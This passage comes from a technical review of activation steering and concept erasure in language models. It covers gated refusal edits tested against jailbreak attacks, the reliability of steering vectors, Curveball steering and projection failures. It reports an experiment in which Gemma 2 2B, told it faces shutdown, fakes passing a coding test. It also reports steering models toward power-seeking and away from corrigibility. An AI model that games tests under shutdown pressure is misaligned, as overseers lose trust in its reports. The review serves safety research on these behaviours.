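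For example, suppose the third entry of the activation is 0 for every harmless prompt and usually 2 for harmful ones, and the refusal vector is r = (0, 3, 0). A matrix that multiplies the third entry by r/2 gives zero for the harmless activation (2, 1, 0) and r for the harmful activation (2, 1, 2). For a harmful prompt whose third entry is 1, it gives half of r, which may not be enough to make the model refuse.

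Although the added vector varies with the input, the whole edit is one fixed matrix, I + λΔ. It is therefore still linear, and it cannot isolate the combination (1, 1) in the sycophancy example. It works only if harmful prompts have some component that harmless prompts lack. In real models, harmless activations have at least a small component in most directions, so the researchers treated the smallest components as zero.

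The tests used 100 harmful questions for each of seven kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attacks the model resisted, followed by its average score on harmless tasks, including mathematics and questions that only sound dangerous.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 67 | 21% / 78 | 25% / 64 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100% / 29 | 100% / 20 | 99% / 2 |
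| CAST | 81% / 30 | 67% / 30 | 73% / 25 |
| AlphaSteer | 92% / 67 | 97% / 76 | 98% / 62 |

The refusal vector was strong enough to stop nearly every attack, so the difficulty was applying it to the right prompts. CAST's gate opened on mathematics problems, and accuracy on both mathematics tests fell to zero in all three models. AlphaSteer kept the scores on harmless tasks nearly unchanged and still stopped most attacks. Its worst result was with Llama, which resisted only 63% of attempts using an attack called Cipher. The refusal vector itself stopped all of those attempts, so the failures came from the matrix that should have reproduced it.

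AlphaSteer did less well on toxicity in the comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. It left 16.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's output toxic, slightly more than the 14.2% with a fixed vector. They point out that such a flexible method can overfit when there are few examples. Its matrix has nearly 13 million entries for an activation of 3,584 entries.

### Side effects across models

Tests of a gate usually cover the target behaviour and a few general abilities. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of behaviours, using 17 datasets and five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They edited each model to increase harmful compliance, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, one at a time. They then measured changes in other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

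The side-effect score is the root mean square of the changes on the untargeted datasets, so gains and losses do not cancel out. For example, changes of +6, −6 and 0 points give about 4.9. Reasoning was stable, with average side effects below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, in one case worsening by 76%. An edit that reduced contradictions of a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Both methods that projected out a direction made hallucination worse on average in Gemma.

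To limit such damage, Siu and colleagues normally rejected edits that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on everyday instructions. Dropping this check allowed stronger edits but often more than doubled the side effects. They then tried a gate based on CAST, again without the check.

The gated edits were as effective against harmful compliance as the strongest ungated ones, with side effects closer to those under the check. Against hallucination, they were generally more effective than either kind of ungated edit, with slightly more side effects than under the check. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set its threshold, so it opened too often.

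Gating also did not make the directions more specific. In Llama, a gated edit against one form of hallucination made the model more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests. A gate can limit which inputs an edit acts on, but the edit still has all its effects on those inputs.

### Whether a successful gate implies several failure modes

The success of conditional edits does not show that failures take different forms on different inputs. The calculation above did not assume this, yet the gate lowered bad answers from 19% to 3.7%. Even if every failure had the same direction, the gate would have helped just as much by sparing good inputs from the edit.

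Whisper seems to be a case of this kind. One fixed subspace from ESC-50 removed nearly all the invented text in two other collections of sounds, so it apparently captured something that most of these failures share. The gate was useful because the same projection interfered with the transcription of real speech. The refusal vector in the AlphaSteer experiments is similar, since it stopped almost every attack when applied to every input.

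Evidence for several failure modes would have to come from the failures on which the gate opens. Keeping the gate fixed, one could compare removing a single subspace for all of these failures with removing a separate subspace for each context, with the same number of directions removed from each input. If separate subspaces fixed more failures for the same damage to good answers, the failures would probably differ internally. If they didn't, the conditional edit's advantage would come from the gate's selection of which inputs to edit.

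## Uneven steering effects and edits that follow curves

Adding the same vector to every input can have very different effects on different inputs, and on some it makes the intended behaviour less likely. This may be because the behaviour takes several internal forms that each need their own edit, or because activations lie along curves, so a straight push moves some of them out of the region the model normally uses. The uneven effects could also come from a poorly estimated vector, in which case a better fixed vector might be enough.

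### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering separately for each input. They used 40 sets of questions, each question with two possible answers, one of which shows a given trait or behaviour. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, they measured the gap between the model's score for that answer and its score for the other, and recorded how the gap changed as they added the difference in means at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

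The gap should grow as the steering strength increases, but in several datasets it shrank for almost half of the questions. Some of the least responsive datasets had two clusters of questions, and steering had the opposite of its intended effect on one of them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training examples would make steering more reliable. They built vectors for 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B using seven types of prompt, which combined instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers in different ways. Every type worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors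 in Language Models*, reports a range of 29% to 43% across prompt types.

These counts include very small changes. If the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the question counts as moving the wrong way, even though the model still gives the same answer. The studies also tested only vector addition, and projection may fail on different inputs.

### Agreement among the differences

A difference in means is the average of the differences between paired examples. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and this average. Datasets with higher similarities had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

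The thesis's figures indicate how much the individual differences vary in direction. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their average is shorter than they are. In the datasets that responded best to steering, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector. In the worst, it was more than four times as long. If all the individual differences in a dataset are equally long, their mean cosine with the average is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst. So even where steering works well, most of the difference between a given pair of examples lies outside the steering direction.

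Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this separation strongly predict how well steering works across several model families. In artificial data with known features, these measures tracked whether the difference in means gave the right direction. But the evidence from real models is correlational, and Gao and colleagues point to work by Bas and Novak in which separation did not reliably predict success.

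Agreement also depends on how researchers write the examples. In Braun's thesis, prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave individual differences that agreed far more closely. In most datasets, ten pairs of these prompts gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but the vectors steered no better. Low agreement may therefore be a warning sign when comparing datasets, but it doesn't show by itself that a behaviour has many internal forms.

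### Answer labels

Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their examples so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, or Yes as often as No. The vectors still steered better towards some labels than others, and the favoured label differed between datasets. In some datasets, the labels explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

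Changes in answer labels can look like separate forms of a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour always adds (1, 0) to the activation, while changing the answer from A to B adds (0, 3) and changing it from B to A adds (0, −3). The individual differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which matches the behaviour's direction exactly, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. The differences form two clusters that point in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.8), even though the behaviour has the same direction in both.

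The choice of vector also matters. In the thesis, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8, but correlations across individual questions were much weaker and sometimes negative. If certain questions involved a different form of the behaviour, several vectors for that behaviour should fail on them. The weak correlations suggest that many failures depend on the particular vector as well as the input.

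### Failed steering with simpler explanations

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used k-means to group failed prompts by five features of their activations. The tasks had one-token answers, such as naming a capital's country or continuing a sequence. Each group's share of the failures is a range over three kinds of task.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Main sign |
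|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative component along the steering direction |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | The features match those of successful prompts, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Unstable | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have little effect, and the component along the direction is small |

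Billa attributes the first and largest group to missing knowledge, since the model does not seem to represent the concept on those prompts. A negative component describes where the activation starts, not which way it moves under steering, because adding the direction always raises that component. So these cases alone don't show that the inputs need a different direction.

The same study suggests that curvature does not explain every steering failure. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe classified the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering had no effect in early layers. It worked in later layers, where the model's output step could already decode the answer from the activation. A straight boundary can therefore separate two groups accurately at a layer where adding a vector has no useful effect.

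A small part of the vector can also cause much of the trouble. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how a training loss, which is low when the model's first token fits the intended behaviour, responds to small changes in a steering vector. A change u alters the loss by approximately

g·u + ½ uᵀHu

where g is the slope and the matrix H, known as the Hessian, describes how the slope itself changes. Directions in which H has a large effect are "sharp", meaning that small steps along them can cause large and erratic changes.

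The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, including sycophancy and toxicity. In each case, they found the 15 sharpest directions and steered with only the part of the steering vector that lay in those directions. This pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, though that part typically made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length.

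Subtracting it barely changed the vector's length and direction. The cleaned vector outperformed the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text across three tasks. Because the cleaned vector is the same for every input, at least some of the unreliability comes from a flaw in the original vector that a global edit can avoid.

However, the cleaning hardly changed the first token's probabilities. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues both measured scores for a one-token answer, so the result doesn't show that cleaning would help with the inputs they counted as moving the wrong way. Azizi and colleagues also found that the original vector had the wrong sign at most layers in three of their four tasks, which is a more basic problem.

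### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao and colleagues explain uneven steering effects while still treating concepts as linear directions. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concept directions must overlap. Moving an activation towards one concept therefore also changes others, and whether that helps depends on what the activation already contains.

In one account of uneven steering effects, the axis of an imaginary cylinder is the direction of the change that would turn a particular answer into a fluent one expressing the concept. A steering vector estimated from many inputs usually points somewhat away from this axis. Its component along the axis moves the answer towards the concept, while its sideways component can speed up or suppress the change, depending on which way it points around the cylinder. The range of sideways directions that help, called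 a sensitive sector, is different for every input.

The theory implies that sensitive sectors are hard to predict. Suppose activations have two entries and there are three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept or a mixture of the first two. The difference alone isn't enough to tell which, and the same sideways push could help in one case and hurt in the other.

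Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the vector kept the text coherent at higher strengths, but the concept also took more steering to appear. They then compared pairs of inputs and found that inputs with similar differences did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

This is compatible with the results on agreement, which predict how well steering works for a whole dataset but not for a single input. However, a near-zero correlation is weak support for the theory, because noise in the measured strengths would also produce one. Any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part at right angles to it, so the split is not evidence of a cylinder either. Experiments that optimised vectors for individual inputs provide more direct evidence. As the steering strength increased, the helpful and unhelpful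 sideways directions for a given input changed little.

If the hypothesis is right, knowing the kind of failure would not be enough to choose a correction, because the best correction would also depend on the rest of the activation.

### How Curveball steering works

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, start from the idea that activations lie on curved surfaces. Their method moves each activation along a curve, using a polynomial kernel, which compares two activations by

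k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

where γ is a constant and the power p is 2 or 3. With two entries, p = 2 and γ = 0, this equals the ordinary dot product of (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expansion of y. The kernel therefore treats each activation as if it also contained squares and products of its entries, without computing that longer list. A straight line in the expanded space can be a curve in the original one. The product of two entries is also what a linear probe would need to solve the exclusive-or example.

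The method has five steps:

1. Find a small set of coordinates that capture most of the variation among the expanded training activations. This is kernel principal component analysis.
2. Average these coordinates over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the steering direction ẑ.
3. For each new token, compute the coordinates φ(x) of its activation and add αẑ, where α is the strength.
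4. Convert the result back into an activation. The expansion has no exact inverse, so the method uses an approximation, φ⁻¹.
5. Add back the remainder r = x − φ⁻¹(φ(x)), which is whatever the coordinates failed to capture in the original activation.

The complete edit is

x' = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αẑ) + r

Suppose the only coordinate is the square of the activation's first entry, and that entry is always positive. The activation (1, 0.5) has the coordinate 1, which converts back to (1, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). Adding 3 to the coordinate gives 4, which converts to (2, 0), and adding back the remainder gives (2, 0.5). For the activation (4, 0.5), the same shift takes the coordinate from 16 to 19, and the result is about (4.36, 0.5). The shift moves the first activation by 1 but the second by only about 0.36.

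With more coordinates, the direction of movement can also vary. Curveball therefore adapts to the activation without a gate, but it has no way to avoid editing when the answer would already be good.

### Evidence that the curves matter

The shortest path between two points along a curved surface is longer than the straight line between them, so the ratio of the path's length to the line's length can measure distortion. This ratio is about 1.57 for opposite ends of a half circle.

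Raval and colleagues estimated this ratio using variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into short codes and rebuild them. For 500 random pairs from each of four datasets, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distributions differed between datasets.

The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems, because path length is measured between rebuilt activations and straight-line distance between the short codes. If rebuilding tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even on a flat surface. The path length also increases where the autoencoders disagree, which can happen because there is little data.

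In a second test, they controlled the curvature by placing two classes of points on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions, then steered points from one class to the other. At low curvature, Curveball and linear steering performed about equally well. At high curvature, linear steering pushed points far from the data, while Curveball's points strayed about a third as far. Curveball came at least as close to the target class in 72.9% of all settings.

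But the spheres with higher curvature were also smaller, so a push of the same length went further past the data. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of overshooting, and a better choice of strength might also reduce overshooting.

The language model tests used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini (about 4 billion parameters). For four behaviours, the researchers measured the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. For four traits, another model scored written answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase for linear steering, then for Curveball.

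| Target | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21% / 17% | 2.1% / 93.4% |
| Power-seeking | 16% / 47% | 2.9% / 14.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 15% / 28% | 2.3% / 6.7% |
| Self-awareness | 14% / 24% | 0.6% / 25.4% |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |

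Curveball beat linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. In written answers, it won three, lost four and tied one. In Llama, the average increase in trait score was 49 with linear steering and 28 with Curveball. Some of the multiple-choice wins were also over a very weak baseline, since linear steering had almost no effect on the four behaviours in Phi. This might mean that the chosen layer or strengths were unsuitable.

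The goal in all these tests was to produce a behaviour, such as power-seeking or rudeness, so they don't show whether Curveball can remove one. None of the tests targeted hallucination, sycophancy or harmful compliance.

### Clusters of directions

Raval and colleagues suggest that Curveball works because different activations need different directions. They grouped Llama's activations for answers that did not show corrigibility and computed a separate linear vector for each group. These vectors pointed away from the overall steering vector and formed their own clusters. When they took small Curveball steps from many activations, the distribution of step directions also had several peaks.

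Braun's thesis seems to contradict this by concluding that neither high variance nor a distribution with several peaks explains why some behaviours are unreliable to steer. But that conclusion is about the lengths of the individual differences, whose distribution had a single peak in all 36 datasets, whereas Raval and colleagues looked at directions.

The answer-label example shows how both studies can be right. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same length, about 3.16, but point in different directions, so a plot of lengths has one peak and a plot of directions has two. The thesis identifies disagreement in direction as the main cause of unreliable steering, so the two studies agree that directions vary from input to input.

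These results don't show whether the clusters cause the failures. The detailed cluster analysis used corrigibility in Llama, the only behaviour-choice comparison that Curveball lost. The questions offered options A and B, so the clusters might reflect the answer labels. The peaks in Curveball's steps also partly reflect the method, which could produce varied steps even if the model didn't need them.

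If Curveball adapts well, it should take larger steps when an activation is further from its paired example with the behaviour. The correlation between step size and this distance was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, which suggests some useful adaptation, but it was −0.42 for corrigibility. For the four traits it was between 0.00 and 0.14, which fits the lack of a consistent advantage in written answers. Raval and colleagues suggest checking this correlation before choosing between the two methods.

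To test whether the clusters matter, one could steer each cluster with its own linear vector, then repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen groups. If steering works better with the real clusters after the answer labels are balanced, that would be good evidence that the inputs need different edits.

### Erasing information that linear methods leave

A separate problem is that INLP and LEACE hide a property only from linear classifiers. Nonlinear concept erasure tries to hide it from nonlinear classifiers too. IGBP trains a nonlinear classifier, moves every activation towards the boundary between its classes, and repeats. Obliviator, a later method, removes predictive directions from an expanded set of features. Its output can have a different number of entries from the original activation, and then the model can't use it directly.

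Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE to remove such information while staying close to activations that occur naturally. It makes many small edits, and for each one it does the following:

1. Use a nonlinear classifier to find the direction in which its prediction of the property changes fastest at this activation. The method trains a new classifier every eight rounds, in case information remains that the old one could not use.
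2. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface of natural activations around that point.
3. Keep only the part of the classifier's direction that lies within those directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
4. Move the activation along the result, by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

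For example, suppose the classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8), but nearby activations differ only in their first entry. MANCE reduces the direction to (0.6, 0) and changes only that entry. The second entry might contain something the model needs, and no natural activation nearby has a different value there.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in spread between the two classes. Avitan and colleagues tested it on activations from the middle layers of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, the gender of people in biographies, and the safety of responses. For each, they chose other information to preserve, such as a person's profession when erasing gender.

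They then trained new nonlinear classifiers on the edited activations. The table shows how many percentage points higher these classifiers' accuracy was than that of always guessing the most common label. Each column's averages include only cases where the edit lowered accuracy on the information to be preserved by no more than that column's limit.

| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 5 points lost |
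|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| MANCE++ without the natural-surface limit | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

MANCE++ stayed within the 5-point limit on loss in 38 of the 39 combinations of model and property. In 34 of them, it brought the classifier within half a point of guessing. The version that could move activations in any direction left more information and stayed within the limit in only 32 cases, so keeping close to natural activations helped. The result for Obliviator is harder to interpret, because one table in the paper lists all 39 cases as within the limit and another lists only 13.

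The advantage was largest for gender, which is closely tied to profession in these biographies. For sycophancy, linear methods had already removed what the classifiers could detect, so MANCE had nothing left to remove. Razdan and Balamurugan could still detect such traits with probes after applying LEACE, perhaps because they fitted their edits on only 120 examples, compared with 7,200 per setting here.

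Nonlinear erasure solves a problem for some properties, but the sycophancy result gives little reason to expect it to fix sycophantic answers where a linear edit fails. Avitan and colleagues measured only what classifiers could read from activations, and did not test whether models with edited activations wrote less sycophantic or safer answers. Raval and colleagues scored written answers, but for added traits such as humour. Neither study counted how often a model still hallucinated, gave in to a user or complied with a harmful request after a nonlinear edit.

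## Why failures survive a projection

Bad behaviour can remain after a projection even when no failure mode was missed. The model may never have relied on the removed direction, or other components may carry the same signal. Later layers may rebuild what the projection removed, and some edits that resemble projections only shrink a signal. Choosing a different subspace for each input would do little about any of these problems, so it helps to find the cause before making the edit more complicated.

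### Directions the model does not use

Researchers can read a behaviour from a direction, steer along the direction, or project it out. A direction that works for reading and steering may not remove the behaviour when projected out. Suppose a model gives in to the user whenever the first entry of an activation is above 1, and the second entry has no effect. The estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is only partly right. Steering the activation (0, 0) by 2 units gives (1.2, 1.6), so the model gives in. But projecting the direction out of (3, 0) leaves (1.92, −1.44), and the model still gives in.

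Steering can succeed even with a partly correct direction, because a large enough push along it eventually changes the output. Projection only removes the activation's component along the direction, so it can change behaviour only if later layers depended on that component. Projection is therefore a stricter test of whether a model uses a direction, and researchers call it a necessity check.

The way researchers train a probe can lead them to a direction the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes that predict a number, such as a year. If the entries of the activation are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each entry is

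w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the entry's covariance with the property, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty. Suppose a useful entry has a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4, while an irrelevant one has a chance covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the irrelevant entry. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.01.

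To test this in Llama 2 7B, they took pairs of people born in different decades. They replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other person's, and checked whether the model's predicted birth decade changed to match. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 with a penalised probe, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to produce the change. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted birth years more accurately than the penalised one on the data used to fit it.

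As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the vector of covariances, which for a yes-or-no property is the difference in means. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark could change a model's verdicts more with a difference in means than with a trained classifier's direction.

The clearest test of whether a direction is necessary for sycophancy comes from Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*. They again challenged correct answers to trivia questions, in eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations when it abandoned the correct answer with activations when it kept it on the same question. The resulting direction predicted whether the model would abandon its answer on new questions with an AUROC below 0.70 in every model under 7 billion parameters, and between 0.71 and 0.78 in the three larger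 ones. In three of the eight models, they then projected the direction out at every layer.

| Model | AUROC | Correct answers abandoned before the edit | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Only Qwen2.5 7B clearly improved, and it still abandoned correct answers about three-quarters as often as before. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior. Three models are too few to establish that, and the interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes the effect found in the 7B model. Llama's interval excludes an effect of that size, although 13% of Llama's answers in this experiment broke down into repetition, with and without the edit.

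The blog post *Emotion steering moves cheat* reports that adding a direction changed how often a model cheated, while suppressing directions had little effect in most tests. Gemma 2 2B had failed a coding test seven times, faced shutdown if it failed again, and could fake a pass. It cheated in 26% of unsteered answers. Steering towards calm and confidence raised this to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%. The author then trained probes on activations from the answers and subtracted the probes' directions at every token. In five of six tests, the cheating rate changed by no more than about 10 percentage points.

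This is weak evidence about steering and suppression in general, because the added and suppressed directions were different. Each test also had only 30 to 50 answers, so any one of them could have missed a 20-point change. In the same study, probes on activations from before the answer had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within a condition but were close to chance on new conditions. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the condition, and the suppressed directions may have had a similar flaw.

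Even when a projection doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may still need the information the projection targets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an activation stores a yes-or-no signal twice, as (1, 1) or (0, 0), and a probe happens to use only the first entry. Projecting that entry out leaves (0, 1) or (0, 0). If later layers read the second entry, the behaviour doesn't change.

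Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. A probe trained after the projection was almost always as accurate as the old one. On two of the three tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. In nine of ten combinations of network type and task, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions with INLP destroyed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above guessing, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces of the same rank.

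This problem affects probe directions more than differences in means. In the example, the difference in means is (1, 1), so projecting it out removes both copies, in line with the LEACE proof. Training a new probe on the edited activations is a quick way to detect leftover copies. If the new probe works, the projection was too narrow to test necessity.

In one of Jiang's runs, however, the network still solved the task even though the new probe performed at chance. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, lists several ways a removed cue can still affect a decision. The information may have a nonlinear form, other units may carry it, or it may already have influenced later computation.

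### Other components that carry the signal

Removing one component from a network often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest, because other components seem to make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In a well-studied case, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to the prediction "Mary". But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, as eight backup heads roughly triple their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

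Tests on the intact model tend to miss such backups because removing one has little effect while the main heads still work. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head both with the main heads present and with them gone, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It also tended to agree with direct measurements of repair in other GPT-2 mechanisms, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12.

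In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this apparent repair is present before anyone removes anything. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons. When the researchers gave these neurons the values they would have had for the opposite statement, the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verdicts fell by 52.7% to 56.6%. This edit reverses the neurons' signal, so deleting the signal would probably narrow the gap less.

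They describe any edit to a core neuron as a dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false one. For the true statement, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 and 2. Setting it to zero, a common way of removing a component, is a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. An ordinary projection can overshoot in the same way, since it also sets a component to zero.

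The researchers measured how much each of 81 directions in later parts of the networks, such as single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. For most of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is the contribution when the core neurons favour neither verdict, and "gain" measures how the direction responds to the core. Directions with positive gain, called relays, reinforce the core's signal, and those with negative gain, called counterweights, oppose it.

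For example, a counterweight with an own value of 1 and a gain of −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the unedited model, so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. Its gain stays the same, and its contribution rises because the edit weakens the core, which the neuron already opposed in the unedited model. Someone who compared only the intact and edited models might wrongly conclude that the neuron had switched on to compensate for the edit.

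Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable response. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at the doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the dose fell.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded in the most systematic earlier study that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the activations after a component is removed, and part to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

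The formula describes one task well, but it doesn't establish a single cause for all self-repair. The 81 directions were chosen for their association with words about truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ among other directions. In the GPT-2 example, three of the ten testable heads did not follow the formula.

Partial edits could help distinguish the two accounts. A dormant backup should contribute nothing until the main components have weakened past some point, while a counterweight changes steadily from the start. In GPT-2, the backups responded more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, and they already contributed a little in the intact model. Both observations fit a counterweight at least as well as a dormant backup.

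The same test works under either account when a failure survives a projection. Researchers can apply the projection, hold later components at the outputs they had in the unedited model, and count the failures again. If failures fall further than they did with the projection alone, changes in those components had been sustaining them. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight heads their method ranked highest, GPT-2's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Neither study applied the test to a safety behaviour, but such compensation could be one reason why projecting sycophancy directions out of one layer barely changed a model's next words in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

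### Signals that later layers rebuild

After a projection removes a signal at one layer, later blocks can recompute it from what remains in the residual stream or from earlier tokens.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, provides a clear example from model merging, which combines two fine-tuned models by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. The merged model's activations also contain an interaction term, the part that the two separate changes don't account for:

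I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

The four activations come from the merged model, the two fine-tuned models and the original. If one entry is 8 in the merged model, 3 and 4 in the fine-tuned models and 1 in the original, its interaction term is 8 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 2.

Zhu subtracted this term at a single layer of merged versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and measured it again at the end of the network. After erasure at layer 3 or 8 of 28, the term returned to at least 99% of its original length, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its original direction. It returned to 94% after erasure at layer 14 and to 84% after erasure at layer 20. The early erasures had almost no effect on the output, but erasures at layers 20 to 25 had a lasting effect. The weights that produced the term were still in place, so the model could produce it again if enough layers remained after the erasure.

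The edit could fail even without rebuilding. In merged models whose performance had collapsed, erasing the term throughout the answer repaired none of the damage, so the term had not caused the collapse.

LEACE does not prevent rebuilding either, since its guarantee covers only the activations it edits. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object is in a model trained on astronomical data. After the next attention block, a linear probe could predict the measure with an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure.

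The number of directions removed can determine whether a model recovers. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times. For each of 42 questions that the model answered correctly, they removed the direction for a concept that the question was about, during the second loop only. The model still answered all 42 correctly. When they removed ten directions instead, it answered only 6 correctly. When they removed ten random directions, at least 87% of the answers were still correct.

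The researchers also tracked the original answer's return in an experiment where they replaced one concept with another during the second loop. In the trials where this failed to change the final answer, the answer implied by the new concept reached a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of the fourth loop, its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer ranked first again.

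These settings differ from safety behaviours. Zhu studied a side effect of merging and made no claims about safety behaviours, and Wang and Reid studied factual answers. A looped model also has unusual opportunities to recover because it processes everything again. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer, where removing one direction left 72% of answers correct and removing ten left 64%. The ten directions were also chosen separately for every activation, so the experiment does not show what removing one fixed subspace of rank ten would do.

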